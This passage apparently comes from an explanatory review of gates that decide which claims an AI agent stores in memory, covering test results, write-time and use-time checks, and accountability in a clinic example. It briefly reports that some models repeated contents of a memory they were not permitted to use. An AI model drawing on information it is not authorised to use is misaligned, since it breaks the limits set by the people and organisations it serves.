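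The published rates for the two conversation sets correspond to these counts:

| Model | LoCoMo: true claims admitted (of 50) | LoCoMo: false claims admitted (of 50) | MSC: true claims admitted (of 41) | MSC: false claims admitted (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 15 | 38 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 7 | 38 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 11 | 39 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 8 | 38 | 18 |

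Gemma and Llama 4 Scout used a threshold that rose as the store filled, so the four models' results are not strictly comparable. All four did better than chance, but two admitted more than half of the false claims from MSC.

False claims will usually be rarer in practice than in these tests, which makes the gate less useful. Suppose 5% of 1,000 incoming claims are false, and the gate performs as it did with Qwen on LoCoMo. It would reject 35 of the 50 false claims, but also 399 of the 950 true ones. By the cost rule, this gate is worth using only if admitting a false claim is more than about 11 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

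Zhang and Li think the gate rejected so many true claims from LoCoMo because its prompt asks for explicit support, while many facts in those conversations are implied or spread over many turns. The MSC claims came from statements such as a speaker saying they had worked as a nurse for ten years.

The conversation tests were probably easier than ordinary use. The gate checked claims by searching the store for supporting text, and the researchers had already put the correct facts there. They also made each false claim by changing one concrete detail, such as "Sweden" to "Germany", and the mistakes that models make unprompted can be harder to spot.

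In the conversation tests, the same model extracted the claims and judged them, so it could repeat its own misreading. On the synthetic texts, asking for ten ratings instead of one raised the true share of the admitted claims by at most two percentage points. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 helped more, cutting the false share with Qwen from 6.9% to 1.2%.

Some gates do not check whether a claim is supported. As Zhang and Li describe it, a system called A-MAC admits claims by their likely usefulness, which it estimates from their novelty, their recency and the chance that a later task will need them. If Alice graduated in 2012, the claim that she graduated in 2015 is just as new, recent and relevant as the truth, so such a gate cannot distinguish them. A system could still use the gate to keep trivial claims from crowding the store, then check the support for the rest.

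### Mistakes that nobody planted

For their main test, an audit called DerivAudit, Liu and Zhao examined 400 memories that language models had written from two sets of conversations, without editing them to plant errors. They reached a clear verdict on 391. The conversations supported 313 of these and did not support the other 78.

In one of the unsupported cases, the conversation included separate mentions of Sharon Brown's hope to set up a sports academy and her supportive social network. According to the stored memory, she was already building the academy, and her network was supporting that effort. The conversation doesn't establish either claim.

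The audit also found that the passages cited for a memory were not enough to support it in 42.5% of cases in one set and 51% in the other. When Liu and Zhao added up to 12 passages from earlier in the same history, about 60% of these poorly cited memories turned out to have support. A gate that checks only the cited passages can therefore reject a memory that the history supports.

The researchers passed the 391 memories through gates that used three different models. Each gate received either the citations alone or the wider history. In a third version, it also checked the parts of the memory and the relations between them.

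| Model | What the gate checked | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | citations only | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3 30B | wider history | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen3 30B | wider history, with parts and relations | 77% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | citations only | 67% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | wider history | 77% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | wider history, with parts and relations | 59% | 94% |
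| Llama 3.3 70B | citations only | 83% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wider history | 90% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wider history, with parts and relations | 88% | 97% |

Without a gate, 20% of the memories in the store would have been unsupported. The best gate in the table would have reduced this to about 13.5%, and the worst to nearly 19%. With the wider history, Gemma and Llama admitted more of the good memories but also more of the bad ones.

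Another of the paper's experiments suggests why. Liu and Zhao built matched sets of valid and invalid memories and scattered the relevant facts through the history. With Qwen, the holistic check caught only 9% of the invalid memories, and the check of separate parts caught only 11%. When the researchers replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages of the same length, acceptance of invalid memories fell from between 65 and 88%, depending on the method, to 10% or less. True facts nearby therefore made a false combination of them look supported, and the length of the text does not fully explain the errors.

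Splitting a memory into individual claims can hide an unsupported relation between them, because each claim may be true. On a separate set of planted errors, Gemma detected 94% of the unsupported relations when it judged each memory as a whole and none when it checked only the individual claims.

Adding checks can also make a gate reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao took valid memories and asked the models to confirm four other true facts as well. Admissions fell from 99% to 98% with Qwen, 97% to 36% with Llama, and 93% to 3% with Gemma. The extra facts came from other memories of the same conversation, but the evidence stayed the same. If that evidence did not cover the extra facts, some of the rejections were reasonable. Even so, an engineer who adds checks should test the gate again on memories she knows are valid.

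Language models also produced the labels in this audit. Two model instances judged each memory, and a third settled disagreements. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels. If 4% of all the labels were wrong, and every error made a gate look worse by marking a good memory as unsupported, the lowest admission rate for unsupported memories would fall from 59% to about 48%, which is still high. The three models audited are open and of moderate size, so a stronger model might do better.

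In the tests where Liu and Zhao found that distorted and missing memories both harm later answers, they chose the memory the model saw. They found a similar pattern when the system retrieved memories itself. Gemma gave misinformation every time it retrieved an invalid memory, and Qwen did so 96% of the time. When the models retrieved a valid memory, Gemma answered correctly 92% of the time and Qwen 86%.

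### Whose memory is it?

Some checks do not require a judgement about meaning. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* tested a search that looked only at memories belonging to the right person, using labels the researchers assumed to be correct. Across 3,767 questions, the share of the required evidence that appeared in the top 20 results rose from 43% to 53%. The search also made 98% fewer comparisons per question because it skipped other people's memories.

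An improvement was almost certain, since all the required evidence belonged to the right person and the filter removed only competing memories. The experiment shows how large the gain was and that it depended on the labels. A random selection of memories of about the same size contained only 6% of the required evidence. The filter had matched or beaten the unfiltered search on every measure, but it did worse on at least one when the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels by removing them, swapping them or making them wrongly exclude a memory.

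Models that had to judge admissibility from the text did badly. On 72 test questions, GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.63 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The goal was a gate that wrongly blocked at most 1% of the required evidence. At that limit, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations, and no threshold for Gemini met it. A rule that read the dataset's labels kept all the required evidence that the search had found. But the same labels defined the violations, so the rule had an unfair advantage.

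On those labels, two human annotators agreed closely about whose memory each item was, but hardly better than chance about whether policy prohibited its use. The results on ownership are therefore much more trustworthy than those on policy.

Three models answered correctly 5 to 7 percentage points more often after the restricted search. That search also found more of the evidence the models needed, so removing inadmissible memories may not have caused the gain. In a separate test with 16 invented scenarios, four models were given a relevant memory that they should not have used. Two never repeated its contents. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated them 16 percentage points more often than when the memory was absent. For Claude Opus 5 the increase was 12.5 points, which could be due to chance in so small a test.

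For the clinic, these results favour using ordinary software to check identity and authorisation. A patient number in a database field identifies whose test result it is more reliably than a model reading the text does, though the clinic still has to make sure the number is right.

### Checking at writing or at use

ConsistencyGate and DerivAudit check a claim when the system writes it to memory. The source conversation is still available then, and one check can serve every later use. Checking early also lets the system stop a false claim before drawing further conclusions from it.

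But a check made when a claim is stored cannot take account of the question asked later, and whether an outdated claim, such as an old flight date, is admissible depends on that question. The check also cannot account for later events, and a replacement rule such as MemStrata's helps only if someone reports the change.

The stored text may change as well. Liu and Zhao had two models repeatedly rewrite and merge memories. The share of memories with an altered time rose from 7–8% at first extraction to 70–91% by the fourth round. The share in which a plan had become a fact, or an uncertain event had become certain, rose from 12–16% to 78–93%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Still, a memory that passes a check in its original wording may not pass after it is rewritten. A system should compare each rewrite with the original source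 rather than the previous summary.

Checking a statement when it is used solves the problem of not knowing the question in advance. Liu and colleagues propose recomputing eligibility for every query and checking again just before any action. In their example, a user queues a data export and then loses access to the data before the job runs. If the system checked only when the user queued the job, the export would go ahead.

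The main drawback is that repeated checking takes time. ConsistencyGate took about a third of a second per claim with Qwen, so checking 20 retrieved memories one after another would add about seven seconds to each answer. A version with a single quick reading took under 0.03 seconds per claim, but on the LoCoMo conversations it let in a larger share of false claims with every model tested. A late check is also impossible if the system has thrown away the source.

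None of these experiments compares early and late checking on the same claims. The high error rates in both directions are a reason not to delete anything important because of a check made when a claim is written. The system could instead store each claim with its source and mark the doubtful ones, as *TRACE* does with quarantine. It could run the full set of checks whenever someone wants to act on a claim. For a draft form, the mark made when the claim was written may be enough.

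### Who answers for an admitted claim that proves false?

Suppose the clinic's gate admits the penicillin claim, the clinician prescribes, and the patient has a severe reaction. A program cannot compensate the patient or lose a licence, so a person or an organisation has to be held responsible for the decision. To find out which, investigators need to know where the error occurred. The laboratory may have mixed up two samples, or a program may have attached the result to the wrong patient. The clinic may have set the threshold too low, or the clinician may have ignored a qualifier on the screen.

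*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's memory can have several authors, including the agent, its user, other agents and the organisation that runs it. The paper proposes that the memory software record the origin of every item and control who may create, approve, edit or delete it. Such a log can show how the false claim reached the clinician, but who is legally liable depends on the law and on the contracts between the clinic and its suppliers.

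A false admission doesn't always mean that someone was at fault. If the clinic admits claims that are exactly 99% probable, about one in a hundred will be false even if every check works perfectly. Whoever set the threshold accepted that risk on behalf of the patients. The clinic should therefore name the person responsible for the threshold, and that person should understand the medical consequences. *TRACE* leaves the weights in its scoring to whoever governs the system, and records the policy's version number so that an investigator can see which version was in force.

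Requiring a clinician to approve each claim makes her formally responsible, but it protects the patient only if she has the evidence and enough time to read it. Zhang and Li warn that people will treat a memory that has passed the gate as verified fact, even though the gate has only compared it with a source that may be wrong. The clinic's screen should therefore show what the gate checked, for example "negative test in 2024, confirmed valid, no later reactions reported", and not just that the claim was admitted.

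The clinic also has duties once it knows the claim was false. If the laboratory mixed up two samples, another patient has the wrong result too. A store that records which decisions relied on which claims would let the clinic find that patient and every prescription based on either result.
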